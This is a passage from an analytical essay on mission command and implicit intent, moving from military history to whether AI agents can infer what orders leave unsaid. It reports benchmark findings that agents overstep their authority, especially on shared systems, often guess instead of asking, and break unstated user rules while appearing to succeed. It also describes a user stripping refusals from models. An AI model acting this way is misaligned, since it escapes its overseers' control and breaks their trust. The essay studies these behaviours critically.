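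Nuclear weapons are an extreme case. In the United States only the president can order their use, and crews check the coded order against codes they already hold before acting on it. They may not act on a guess about what the president would probably want, since a wrong guess could kill millions. Governments have still had to plan for losing contact with their forces. President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling the captains of missile submarines what to do if an attack destroys the government, and one option is reportedly to leave the decision to the captain.

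Untrained subordinates are another reason for tight control. Samuels finds such control understandable when subordinates are "grossly untrained, poorly motivated, or politically suspect", and thinks it may arise when a small professional army expands quickly, as Britain's did in 1914–16. But tight control doesn't guarantee good decisions. The plan for the first day of the Somme in 1916 assumed that senior officers were better at deciding what lower levels should do, and nearly 20,000 British soldiers died that day.

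Coalitions often end up using detailed orders too. A general with long multinational experience told British researchers that if you try mission command on people who don't understand it or are uneasy with it, "you are likely to have chaos". With detailed orders, the partners have less to guess, but they still have to agree on what words such as "delay" mean.

The American definition of mission command calls for decentralised execution "appropriate to the situation", so supporters can correctly answer that the doctrine already allows for all this. But that phrase makes the doctrine hard to test, because if tight control counts as mission command whenever it turns out to be appropriate, no failure could count against the doctrine.

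### How much must a force share before it can loosen control?

Keith Stewart, the Canadian scientist who reviewed the experiments on intent, gives a more definite rule in *Mission Command: Elasticity, Equilibrium, Culture, and Intent* (2006). He starts from Pigeau and McCann's idea that common intent is the sum of explicit intent and the implicit intent relevant to the operation. If that sum falls below some threshold, the risk of wrong or uncoordinated action becomes unacceptable, so a force that shares little implicit intent must make up the difference with explicit orders.

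Stewart adds that people also share knowledge that doesn't matter now but might if the situation changed, and he treats this as a reserve. Nobody can measure intent in units, but invented numbers, including a threshold of 10, make the argument easier to follow.

| | Force used to mission command | Force used to detailed command |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit intent in use | 4 | 9 |
| Implicit intent in use | 8 | 3 |
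| Common intent while the plan works | 12 | 12 |
| Implicit intent in reserve | 4 | 1 |
| Common intent once events make the orders irrelevant | 12 | 4 |

Both forces can carry out the plan. If an unexpected opening makes the orders useless, the force on the left can draw on its reserve and act, while the other has to wait for new orders.

Implicit intent can also become irrelevant, as much of it does when soldiers trained for combat switch to peacekeeping. Headquarters can compensate for a while by sending more detailed instructions. Stewart concludes that a force used to mission command can tighten control when it needs to, but a force used to detailed command can't loosen it on demand. He calls this capacity to shift "elasticity".

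Tighter control overloads headquarters and may make subordinates feel that no one trusts them. Stewart wants commanders to explain why they are taking control, and armies to specify when that control should end. One commander he interviewed kept tight control at the start of an offensive and gradually loosened it as events unfolded.

The argument is plausible but purely theoretical, and Stewart doesn't say how to set the threshold. He also concedes that building the reserve takes years and a lot of money, so an army raising conscripts in a national emergency probably must centralise. He may also be too confident about tightening control, which works only if subordinates who have spent their careers using their own judgement will stop doing so when told.

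Stewart's later article, *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (2009), concerns the purpose of orders and takes the distinction in its title from the American researchers David Alberts and Richard Hayes. A problem-solving order leads subordinates towards the solution the commander has in mind, while a problem-bounding order sets limits and lets them choose any solution within those limits. Alberts and Hayes associated problem solving with the US Army and problem bounding with the British, whose directives were often only a third as detailed.

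Stewart found some support for this. In a survey of 30 British and 30 American officers, over 80 percent of the British said the higher commander's intent mattered most to them, and none chose the assigned task. Among the Americans, 40 percent chose intent and about 30 percent chose the task. In Klein's sample of 35 American intent statements, eight mentioned higher-level goals, possibly because the exercise simulated no higher headquarters. Stewart doesn't consider the evidence conclusive or either approach superior.

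It is a mistake for a commander to write an order that leaves the method open but then accept only one method. Subordinates would do better with a detailed order, because otherwise they have to guess which method the commander wants. Some of the officers in Shattuck's experiment may have been in this position.

### When everyone shares the same mistake

Operation Market Garden failed in September 1944 even though, according to Builder and colleagues, there were extensive briefings and rehearsals and all the key leaders understood Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery's intent. Montgomery planned to drop three and a half airborne divisions in the Netherlands to seize a chain of bridges, the last over the lower Rhine at Arnhem. A British corps would drive north to join the airborne troops, with 20,000 vehicles on a single road.

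They blame the concept, which assumed that German forces in the area were too disorganised to resist. Planners dismissed several warnings that this was wrong, including some from the Dutch resistance. The British division at Arnhem landed six to eight miles from the bridge it was meant to capture, with two half-strength panzer divisions nearby. Its radios barely worked, and General Miles Dempsey, who commanded the ground forces, did not learn of the division's predicament until the fifth day. Of the 10,095 men who went into Arnhem, 2,163 got back across the river.

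This is better evidence against overconfidence than against relying on unstated intent. The assumption about the Germans was an intelligence estimate that people had discussed and defended. A more detailed order based on the same estimate would have failed too.

Before the battle of Ia Drang, Hal Moore prepared his battalion in ways that Finney and Klug credit with saving lives, but the Americans also held an unstated and mistaken assumption about the enemy. Builder and colleagues infer from the brigade's order that the Americans expected the North Vietnamese to be withdrawing, and expected air and artillery support to deal with any surprises. Soon after landing, Moore's men took a prisoner who told them that three battalions were on the mountain nearby, eager to fight.

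Moore then worked out three new concepts in 36 hours, and his officers understood each of them at once, which counts in favour of mission command. Shared background helped the battalion survive the mistake, but it hadn't helped anyone notice it beforehand. Builder and colleagues therefore want a command concept to include the signs that it is wrong. At Arnhem, German armour could have been one such sign, but the division would also have needed a second way to report it.

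### When initiative pulls a plan apart

In August 1914 Germany sent seven armies west under Helmuth von Moltke, nephew of the Moltke who had made short orders a rule. General Alexander von Kluck's First Army was on the outer edge of the advance, beside General Karl von Bülow's Second Army.

On the night of 2 September Moltke told his commanders that he intended to drive the French south-east, away from Paris. Kluck was to follow Bülow and protect the flank. But Kluck was already ahead of Bülow, and obeying would have meant halting while the French escaped. He decided he could serve Moltke's purpose better by pressing on, so he crossed the Marne and left one corps facing Paris.

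A new French army attacked that corps on 5 September. Kluck turned the rest of his troops back to meet it, which opened a gap of roughly forty kilometres between him and Bülow. British and French forces moved into the gap, and the Germans retreated. Moltke had been too far away to resolve this himself and had sent a staff officer, Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, with spoken instructions. Officers later argued whether those instructions had allowed Hentsch to order a retreat.

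German training had encouraged this kind of independence. Stewart retells the story of a Prussian major who excused a mistake by saying he had followed orders. Prince Frederick Charles replied that the king had made him a major because he trusted him to know when not to obey.

The same habit could also win battles. In August 1914, General Hermann von François attacked the Russians in East Prussia when his superior wanted him further back, and he ignored an order to break off. Ten days later, at Tannenberg, he departed from his orders again and completed the encirclement of a Russian army.

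A defender of mission command could put much of the blame on Moltke, who issued few orders in the decisive days. Samuels calls it "umpiring" when commanders state their intent and then don't intervene even when they see their subordinates going wrong. He considers it one way mission command can fail, and his example is Sir Ian Hamilton at Gallipoli in 1915.

This defence is only partly convincing. Moltke gave Kluck a clear task, and Kluck set it aside in favour of the purpose, much as modern doctrine advises when a task no longer fits. But he couldn't see how his decision would affect Bülow or what the French were assembling around Paris. The campaign had other problems, including exhausted troops and long supply lines, so historians still disagree about whether obedience would have saved it. Still, a subordinate can understand the purpose and lack the information to judge how a change will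 affect the units beside him.

### When nobody has to give the order

Unstated intent can also make it easier to commit crimes and to avoid responsibility for them. In a 1993 essay, the British historian Ian Kershaw drew attention to a 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, an agriculture official. Willikens said that Hitler could hardly order everything he meant to do, so everyone had a duty "to work towards the Führer along the lines he would wish".

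Kershaw used the phrase to explain how Nazi rule grew steadily more extreme even though Hitler took little interest in daily administration. Officials competed to anticipate his wishes, and he could approve what they did or keep his distance from it. In annexed Poland, for example, he wanted the regional party leaders to make their territories German and left the methods to them. Arthur Greiser expelled and murdered people on a huge scale. Albert Forster, who ran a neighbouring territory, also took part in mass killing but declared large numbers of Poles to be Germans, which infuriated Greiser.

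Willikens's advice is uncomfortably close to what armies ask of a good subordinate. Pigeau and McCann treat law and ethics as limits that people apply to an order without being told. That protects civilians only if people's shared values are decent, and in Nazi Germany those values often contributed to the harm.

The law requires soldiers to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that any reasonable person would see is illegal. An Israeli court gave a well-known account of this duty after a massacre in October 1956. A brigade commander, Issachar Shadmi, had imposed a curfew on several Arab villages while many villagers were away at work and unaware of it. A battalion commander, Shmuel Malinki, asked what to do about people who came home late. According to Malinki, Shadmi replied with an Arabic phrase meaning "God have mercy on him". Shadmi denied saying this.

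Malinki ordered his men to shoot anyone breaking the curfew. At Kafr Qasim, border police killed nearly fifty people, while officers in some neighbouring villages let latecomers go home. The court convicted Malinki and several others and held that illegality should fly over such an order like a black flag. A separate court acquitted Shadmi of murder and fined him a token sum for exceeding his authority.

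The U.S. Army holds that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. Pigeau and McCann call it "dangerous command" when people hold authority without accepting responsibility for how they use it, and they extend the warning to automated systems. International law also holds commanders liable for crimes they should have known about and failed to prevent, so keeping quiet doesn't fully protect them.

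Explicit orders can be criminal too. In June 1941 the German high command ordered the shooting of captured Soviet political officers. It sent the written text only to the most senior commanders and told them to pass it on by word of mouth. But even a spoken order gives an unwilling officer something to refuse, and a written one also leaves evidence. A subordinate who acts on a wish he has guessed never receives an order that might make him stop and think. Commanders who don't say how to carry out a task therefore need to be explicit about what they forbid, especially when they are angry or in a hurry.

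### Do better communications make it unnecessary?

Commanders who can add instructions at any moment have less reason to leave things unsaid, and may be tempted to take over. Pigeau and McCann give an example from the historian Martin van Creveld: the helicopters stacked above company commanders in Vietnam.

Van Creveld also argued, in a passage that US Marine Corps doctrine quotes, that an organisation short of information must either process more information or arrange its work so that it needs less. The stacked helicopters were an attempt at the first, and mission command is a version of the second. The Marines warn that technology can encourage a dangerous illusion that certainty in war is attainable. The US Space Force's 2024 mission command doctrine tells its members to "resist the temptation to retain control at the highest levels".

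Technology doesn't always hinder mission command. *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles* (Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern, 2026) examines the US armed forces from 1989 to 1993. It scores selected doctrines, technologies and operations as −1, 0 or +1, according to whether each hindered or helped mission command, and adds up the scores over time. Equipment used at the tactical level mostly helped. But networked systems were associated with weaker trust between levels of command, and better radios led superiors to expect constant contact.

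The pattern is plausible because satellite navigation lets a platoon find its own way, while a general whose headquarters has an aircraft tracking the enemy may come to think he knows best. But the researchers chose and coded the events themselves, so the scores reflect their judgement and can't prove that the technology caused the change.

The newest networks could help company commanders coordinate among themselves, or help a division commander direct their companies. Osborn (2026), in *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*, quotes an officer who says that the US Army's latest system gives a division commander the rawest, most recent data, and that every level can see the same data.

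Both seem to have happened in Ukraine. Commanders have used live drone video to direct small groups by radio, much as earlier commanders did from helicopters, but Russian jamming has also cut these links. Military Times' *The Pentagon wants ‘decision advantage.’ Is that enough?* (2026) reports that fast-changing conditions pushed small-unit leaders to make consequential decisions with limited guidance. Vesti.bg's *Иновациите на бойното поле, които преобразяват войната в Украйна* summarises, in Bulgarian, the military analyst Roger McDermott's argument that drones and networks let headquarters see more but don't ensure that exhausted units will carry out its orders properly.

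Defenders of mission command cite Ukraine as proof that subordinates must be able to act alone. The war is good evidence that subordinates will sometimes have to act alone, but nobody seems to have measured whether they then do what their commanders would want, and the war is much weaker evidence of that. If Stewart is right, the units in most danger are those that have relied on a good connection for so long that they have little shared understanding when it fails.

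## Can a machine share the unstated part of an order?

A company of soldiers that loses its radio link has to rely on the understanding it already shares with its commander, and armed forces increasingly want machines that can do the same. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) quotes a US defence strategy of January 2026 that calls for AI agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". An AI agent is software that uses an AI model and tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Days after the strategy, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered $100 million in prizes for software that would let people direct groups of unmanned vehicles in plain language instead of clicking through menus.

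An order such as "keep the crossing open" leaves far more to interpret than a command chosen from a menu. Military writers disagree about whether a machine can handle such orders, partly because they are answering different questions: whether a machine can know what an order leaves out, whether it will act on that knowledge, and who is responsible for the result.

### "Only humans command"

Pigeau and McCann take it as self-evident that only humans command. They define command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission". They classify procedures, rules of engagement, equipment and even the chain of command as control, which people invent to make command possible and to limit risk.

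This definition covers many people who are not commanders. A platoon commander who adapts an order to the situation is commanding, while one who relays it unchanged is only controlling. A soldier cut off from the unit who adapts an order is also commanding, even with nobody to give orders to. B Company's commander at Harn commands in this sense by going downstream to the second bridge. If only humans can command in this sense, a machine can't do what mission command requires of even the most junior subordinate.

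Pigeau and McCann give three reasons why only humans can command: only humans think flexibly enough to solve unexpected problems, only humans have the drive to see a mission through, and only humans accept responsibility for the outcome. The argument about flexible thinking is now the weakest. Davidovic describes agents that take a goal in ordinary words, break it into smaller goals and reorder these when the situation changes, without anyone having programmed the steps. Someone could still deny that this is command, but the definition includes the word "human", so no machine could ever satisfy it, whatever it did. The argument about responsibility is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on how capable the machine is.

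### What would the machine have to know?

Holder (2017) addressed this question for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*. The paper grades a robot's possible responses to a person's intent, mainly by how much interpretation they require and how much they depend on knowledge not supplied with the order.

The attack on Harn can illustrate the scale. "Fly to the north end of the bridge and send pictures" requires little beyond a map and a camera. "Warn me if anything threatens the crossing" requires some idea of what counts as a threat, which might include a rising river as well as a tank. "Help B Company keep the crossing usable" requires nearly everything that B Company's commander knows.

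Holder concluded that an intent statement alone would not be enough for robots, just as it isn't for people. In his view, disciplined initiative separates understanding an intent from following commands, meaning the robot adapts when a path is blocked but still serves the commander's purpose. He thought stated priorities might guide the robot better than prescribed actions, as Winner and colleagues had found with people. For example, a commander could state whether keeping contact with the enemy matters more than rescuing a comrade when the rescue would endanger others. Holder left open how much more the robot would need, and whether people should supply it in advance or with the order.

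Language models now learn much of what an order leaves unsaid in advance, from enormous amounts of text. How much they learn probably varies between the cultural, military and personal layers of implicit intent. This is an inference from how the models learn, since nobody seems to have tested them on each layer separately.

Culture should be the easiest unstated part of an order for a machine to share. A model trained on millions of novels and news reports has ample evidence that someone ordering a hamburger does not want it encased in plastic, and that a commander does not want troops to shelter behind civilians. It is less clear whose culture the model will apply, because its training text comes from many countries with different expectations. AI companies also add their own. Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer who runs Chinese models at home, notes in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding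 It* that these companies train models to refuse some requests to limit their liability or follow a foreign government's rules.

Written doctrine is easy to obtain because armies publish their manuals and officers have argued about them in print for decades. A model can therefore probably define "seize" better than a tired lieutenant can. But armies define some terms differently, and a model that has learned all the definitions still has to work out which one applies. A unit's own procedures may also be secret or unwritten.

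The habits of one commander are the hardest to learn, because they are mostly unwritten. A model can't learn from public text that a particular battalion commander wants bad news at once, or that he never mentions demolition because he thinks it goes without saying.

An agent could, however, read every order the commander has ever signed and keep a memory of earlier missions, which is much more than a new company commander gets from a two-day handover. But such an archive mostly contains what the commander said. To learn how he turns wishes into words, the agent also needs cases in which somebody noted what he had wanted. Transcripts of backbriefs, with the commander's corrections, might therefore be more useful than a much larger collection of orders. Shattuck's finding about time served together also suggests that people may have less of an advantage here than the theory implies.

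Direct evidence from military users is thin. Nichols says he knows agents can receive intent because he has failed at conveying it, refined it and eventually learned how. Since 2023 he has run agents, now dozens of them, on six graphics cards and a stack of small computers in his basement. Their mission is to buy underpriced AI hardware before scalpers can hoard it for sale to China. His account suggests one person can teach agents his expectations by correcting them repeatedly. But he chose the task, wrote the intent and judged the results, and he concedes nobody audits him. It is also much easier to judge whether a purchase was a bargain than whether a company should have left its bridge.

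Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, reach a more mixed verdict. They ask whether a machine can meet each principle of mission command, including trust, shared understanding, intent and initiative. For several principles their answer is "Yes and No", depending on what the machine can do, its role and what the people around it are doing. They also argue that as robots gain autonomy, the human role moves from control to command. In their view, the popular demand for "meaningful human control" assumes simple machines and a human who micromanages them. They seem right about where the work is going, but their verdicts are their own judgements, not test results.

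Even a well-informed machine would not fully share the background in Clark's sense unless the commander also knew what it knew. In people, one ability is good evidence of another, so an officer who can plan a river crossing can almost certainly read a clock. Nichols cites tests in which an Anthropic model succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that would take a human expert 30 hours. The same model failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A good backbrief from such an agent is therefore weaker evidence of how it will handle the next problem than one from an officer. Nichols sensibly wants to certify agents for particular missions, but implicit intent matters most in situations that nobody foresaw, and a certificate covers only the tasks somebody thought to test.

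### Would every copy make the same mistake?

An army's thousand agents may all be copies of one model. Nichols points out that one soldier's bad day doesn't affect a thousand others, but a flaw in a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) can appear in every copy.

Suppose each of the three company commanders at Harn has an independent 10 percent chance of misreading an order. The chance that all three misread it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. If three copies of a model with the same 10 percent error rate replace them and always respond alike, both chances become 10 percent.

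Copies of a machine are therefore safer when a single misreading would ruin the plan, as in a tightly timed attack, but much more dangerous when one person who read the order correctly could have warned the others.

Real cases will fall between these extremes. Copies of a model sometimes give different answers, and they will receive different local reports. Officers attend the same schools, so their errors aren't independent.

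Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call the wider problem "algorithmic monoculture". They argue that when everyone uses similar AI systems, a force loses the variety of thought that helps it notice deception and surprise. An enemy who finds a decoy that fools one copy of a system can expect it to fool many others.

Engineers can correct every copy of a model at once, whereas the German army put its officers through a winter of courses after the Polish campaign. But someone has to find the flaw first, and a person or a different model would be better at checking the backbrief than a second copy of the same model.

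Copies of a model share the drawback of Pigeau and McCann's imagined clones of the commander, and they don't even think like the commander.

### Will it act on what it knows?

A machine could have all the relevant background and still follow only the letter of its order, like someone working to rule. How it behaves in situations the order doesn't cover matters more to a commander than whether it has anything like the will that Pigeau and McCann describe, and that behavior depends heavily on training. Developers could train an agent to stop and ask, to keep to the literal task, or to press on. The Australian rule that inaction deserves harsher censure than an honest mistake would not affect a machine's behavior unless somebody built it in.

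James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College takes the most radical position in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He expects machines to fight the first and decisive battles of future wars too fast for people to follow, and thinks any force that insists on human supervision will lose. He believes humans should still decide whether to start a war, but that after that they can influence the fighting only through what they wrote beforehand. He expects this commander's intent to run to tens of thousands of pages and to be the last order the commander gives the system.

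Lacey also thinks the machines will pursue the intent "ruthlessly and without moral or humane considerations". Earlier war plans could leave moral limits unsaid because people trusted human commanders to apply them, but staff officers would now have to write all of them into the plans.

A machine can use a much longer statement of intent than a frightened lieutenant who has to remember it. But even tens of thousands of pages can't cover every case, and the machine may treat whatever they omit as permitted. No officer could keep so many pages in mind, so the commander who signed them might not know what he had ordered.

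One of Lacey's examples shows the risk. If losses in the Taiwan Strait become very heavy, he writes, agents might move forces there from other regions or abandon operations in the strait. A president would have strong views about either choice, and many of those views would depend on what allies and enemies had done that morning. Lacey does want people and AI systems to rehearse the intent in thousands of simulations first. This would expose many gaps in it, and is probably the most useful part of his proposal.

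He may be too pessimistic about what the machines will learn. A model trained on enough text to read an order in plain English has also learned a good deal about moral limits from that text. It is less certain to follow those limits, and the people who deploy it can change whether it does. Nichols removes refusals that interfere with his mission from his models. He suggests that military engineers could do the same, train the models on the law of war, and have officials certify the result.

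Nichols's reason is understandable, since no commander wants a subordinate whose scruples come from a foreign company's lawyers. But soldiers have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, and a model's closest equivalent is a trained refusal. Nichols admits that the technique "is not surgical". It could remove refusals that a lawful commander would want to keep, so he re-evaluates his models before using them.

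### Who answers for the result?

Pigeau and McCann agree with Nichols that the basic problem is that an automated system can hold authority but can't accept responsibility. This creates dangerous command, and Pigeau and McCann point out that it also leaves the human commander, who will still have to answer for the system, with less authority over what happens. They call this "ineffectual command" and compare it to the position of General Roméo Dallaire, who took great responsibility for the peacekeeping mission in Rwanda without the power or mandate to carry it out.

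Nichols observes that agents can pass tasks down a chain without passing on the duty to answer for them. An agent that fails has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. He concludes that the human commander bears the agent's share of the burden, so every agent needs a human commander and a record that others can audit. Pigeau and McCann conclude that armed forces should think carefully before giving machines any authority.

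Naming a responsible commander prevents everyone from blaming the software, but it is fair only if the commander could have influenced what the agents did. Nichols is more cautious than his title suggests. He proposes trial units with ten humans each, starting with intelligence and cyber operations, and wants to "hold the line before kinetic force", meaning physical attack.

Davidovic doubts that the human role survives in targeting. In her example, a commander tells an agent that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and asks it to work out which. The agent decides which cameras to trust, whether a radar track and a video track show the same vehicle, and when it has enough evidence. These choices shape the information a person later uses to decide whether to approve an action. The agent is useful because it can take initiative and interpret a loosely worded request, but Davidovic argues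 that the same abilities take judgement away from people. She concludes that, for the foreseeable future, armed forces can't justify using such agents to combine data and manage battles in lethal operations, although she considers a ban unrealistic.

Commanders have always depended on staff officers to sort reports and discard some, but a staff officer answers for that work, and the commander can ask why a report was discarded. A commander might be able to question an agent too, given time. Lacey mentions reports that Israeli commanders early in the Gaza war had only 20 seconds to decide on each target that an AI system proposed. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when these were demonstrably wrong. Davidovic's argument is convincing under that kind of pressure but weaker when a person has an hour and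 can see what the agent left out. It also rests on imagined cases, and she says it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in practice.

### What does US policy require?

The current version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems"), issued in 2023, requires designs that preserve "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), people must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but it can then operate without a person controlling it or approving each shot. US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

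People therefore still supply the "why", but the machine may have to interpret it. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, sets a demanding standard for this in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), saying people must be confident that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

The directive doesn't cover cyberspace capabilities or systems that aren't weapons, so it might not apply to an agent that only picks out the suspicious truck. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

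The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The update is meant to ensure that the AI systems the military adopts "respect the chain of command". Nichols takes "respect" to imply discretion, which only a subordinate can have. But the memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", which most naturally means people and so excludes machines. It also calls for systems that people can steer towards "a given set of objectives", which covers what a commander states but not what he leaves unsaid.

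The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to be public as of early December. In June, Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that a rapid rewrite might shorten testing or curtail human judgement. A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would put the current standard into law and add "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

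The Pentagon is building a new four-star command to field these unmanned systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027.

In a small sample of projects, practice already lags behind the Pentagon's guidelines for AI. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results. Officials on four of the projects said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. That monitoring may be the first chance to notice that every copy of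 a system has misread the same order.

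## How well do AI agents supply what their instructions leave out?

There seems to be no figure for how often AI agents misread military orders, but in 2026 several research teams measured how agents handle everyday requests that leave something out. Most of these tests involve phones, office work or software, so they mainly cover expectations that almost anyone would share.

### Sharing a pair of earphones

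*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, February 2026) scored agents on requirements that users expect but never state. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter work for Labelbox, which supplies data for training and testing AI models. Their 205 scenarios take place on a simulated iPhone and fall into four categories.

| Category | Scenarios | Example of a request | What the user leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
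| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Turn on Do Not Disturb (during a medical appointment) | Emergency contacts should still get through |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Delete old documents to free up space | Keep current projects and anything without a backup |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Forward the project emails to a new vendor | Take out the internal comments on pricing |
| Accessibility | 33 | Set up video calls with my grandmother (from a user with poor eyesight) | Use larger text and voice guidance |

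In one accessibility scenario, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can wear one and listen to a podcast. An agent could do what the user literally asked by just pairing the AirPods. But the phone is playing in stereo, which can send different sound to each ear, and its balance is set far to the right, so one listener would hear much less than the other. To pass, the agent also has to switch to mono, centre the balance and restart the podcast, which pauses when the audio mode changes. In one recorded run, an agent did all of this in eight steps, after looking up the audio settings without being told to.

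A language model simulated the phone by following written rules about what each action does, and another graded the agents against a checklist. An agent passed a scenario only if it met every requirement. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3 percent of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 38.5 percent, and the weakest, a small open model, 4.9 percent. GPT-5.2-pro met about 73 percent of the requirements in an average scenario, so many of its failures were partial.

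By June 2026 the leaderboard for Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence* (2026) listed 30 models. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 53.2 percent, and the newer Opus 4.7 scored 45.9 percent. Each score has a margin of error of about seven points, so the newer model may not be worse, but scores don't rise steadily with each release. The leading models of late 2026 appear to have no published scores on this test, and they may well do better.

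The scores probably understate how well agents do in ordinary use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, which excluded the easiest scenarios. They also didn't let agents ask the user questions. For both reasons, these scores aren't comparable to Shattuck's 34 percent for company commanders.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 failed runs in which an agent met some of the requirements and could have discovered the rest. Often the agent had acted without looking around first. Similarly, Shattuck's unsuccessful company commanders had the intent statement but didn't refer to it. Giving the models more time to think added about one and a half points for two of them and nothing for the others.

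### Looking for the question behind the question

AURA, a system published in June 2026, tries to make agents look up information when they need it. Before the agent looks anything up, a language model estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the literal question is from what the person probably wants to know. Higher estimates allow more lookups, with none below 0.2 and up to three at 0.6.

*AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user in a simulated town who asks, "Where is Lin Wei?" Anyone can see that she is in the café, but the user may want to know whether she is free to talk. The system puts the gap between what the user asked and what the user may want at 0.6, looks up two things, learns that Lin Wei is busy, and stops.

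On 100 questions of this kind, AURA scored 0.804 out of 1 for addressing the unstated need. An ordinary agent with the same tools scored 0.733, and one that could see only public information scored 0.223. So most of the improvement came from letting the agent look things up, and much less from estimating what the user meant. AURA helped most with questions about whether somebody was available. It did slightly worse than the ordinary agent when the unstated need was an underlying goal, which is probably the category closest to command intent.

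Li and colleagues ran most of the experiment on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and also used it to judge the results. Eight human raters who compared AURA with the ordinary agent saw no clear overall advantage and found AURA's answers less accurate. Its answers were nearly twice as long, and its creators concede that its additions often go beyond what it has looked up. A commander might welcome an agent that volunteers more than he asked for, but only if it keeps its guesses separate from what it has found.

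### What happens when the rules are missing?

An order can leave out the goal, the context or the limits on what the receiver may do, and these omissions cause different kinds of failure. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) contains 48 computer tasks, such as scheduling meetings and repairing software, each with a full version and six incomplete ones. The study tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

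| What the instructions lacked | Finished the task | Obeyed the user's rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal, vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules, vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A user will usually notice a missing goal, because the agent stops or produces the wrong thing, but missing rules are harder to spot. Without the rules, the agents finished as often as they did with full instructions, and a user who checked only the result would have found nothing wrong. If the battalion commander at Harn had left out the line forbidding artillery fire near the bridge, a company could have nearly destroyed the bridge while seizing it, then reported success because it had taken the bridge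 on time.

The 4.7 percent figure looks worse than it is. In the scheduling example that Huang and colleagues print, the version without rules also lets the agent use any validation material that seems useful, which the full version forbids. A human assistant would probably have opened it too. Some of the missing goals were equally impossible to supply. One request gave a file's location and some restrictions but didn't say what to do with the file, and the agent was supposed to count its lines. Intelligence alone can't recover a goal that the request gives no evidence of, a limit similar to the one Armstrong and Mindermann proved for preferences.

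The ranking of the models also changed. The two GPT models did best with complete instructions but came fourth and fifth of five on average when something was vague or missing. A force that chose agents by how well they carry out clear orders could therefore pick the wrong ones for situations where intent matters most.

### Do agents guess or ask?

An agent that can't tell what its user wants could ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether agents do, using 69 software maintenance tasks such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service. Each instruction had 32 versions, which varied in how clearly they stated the intent, how precisely they named the target, and how much damage a mistake could do.

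When the instruction named the exact target, 67.9 percent of agents' actions were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6 percent when the target was vaguest. Agents acted almost as often on shared or live systems (64.0 percent of runs), where mistakes could do more damage, as on contained ones (65.5 percent). Depending on the model and harness, agents changed the wrong thing or did more than they should have in 27 to 46 percent of all runs.

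AI agents did worst when their changes affected everyone else. They exceeded their authority in 60 to 77 percent of runs on shared systems, such as those that route traffic, compared with at most 38 percent on tasks that changed a single object. Kluck made a similar mistake in 1914, when a decision that looked sensible from his own army's position opened a gap between it and Bülow's army.

Agents asked a question in 1.7 to 44.5 percent of runs. The rate depended on the harness as well as the model, since one model asked three times as often in one harness as in another. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently more often as the intent did. Ji and colleagues suggest that when the target is missing, the agent can ask something that somebody can answer, such as which of two servers to restart, but when the purpose is vague, it has nothing definite to ask about.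 The lieutenant ordered to hold the bridge until 1800 likewise had little definite to ask about.

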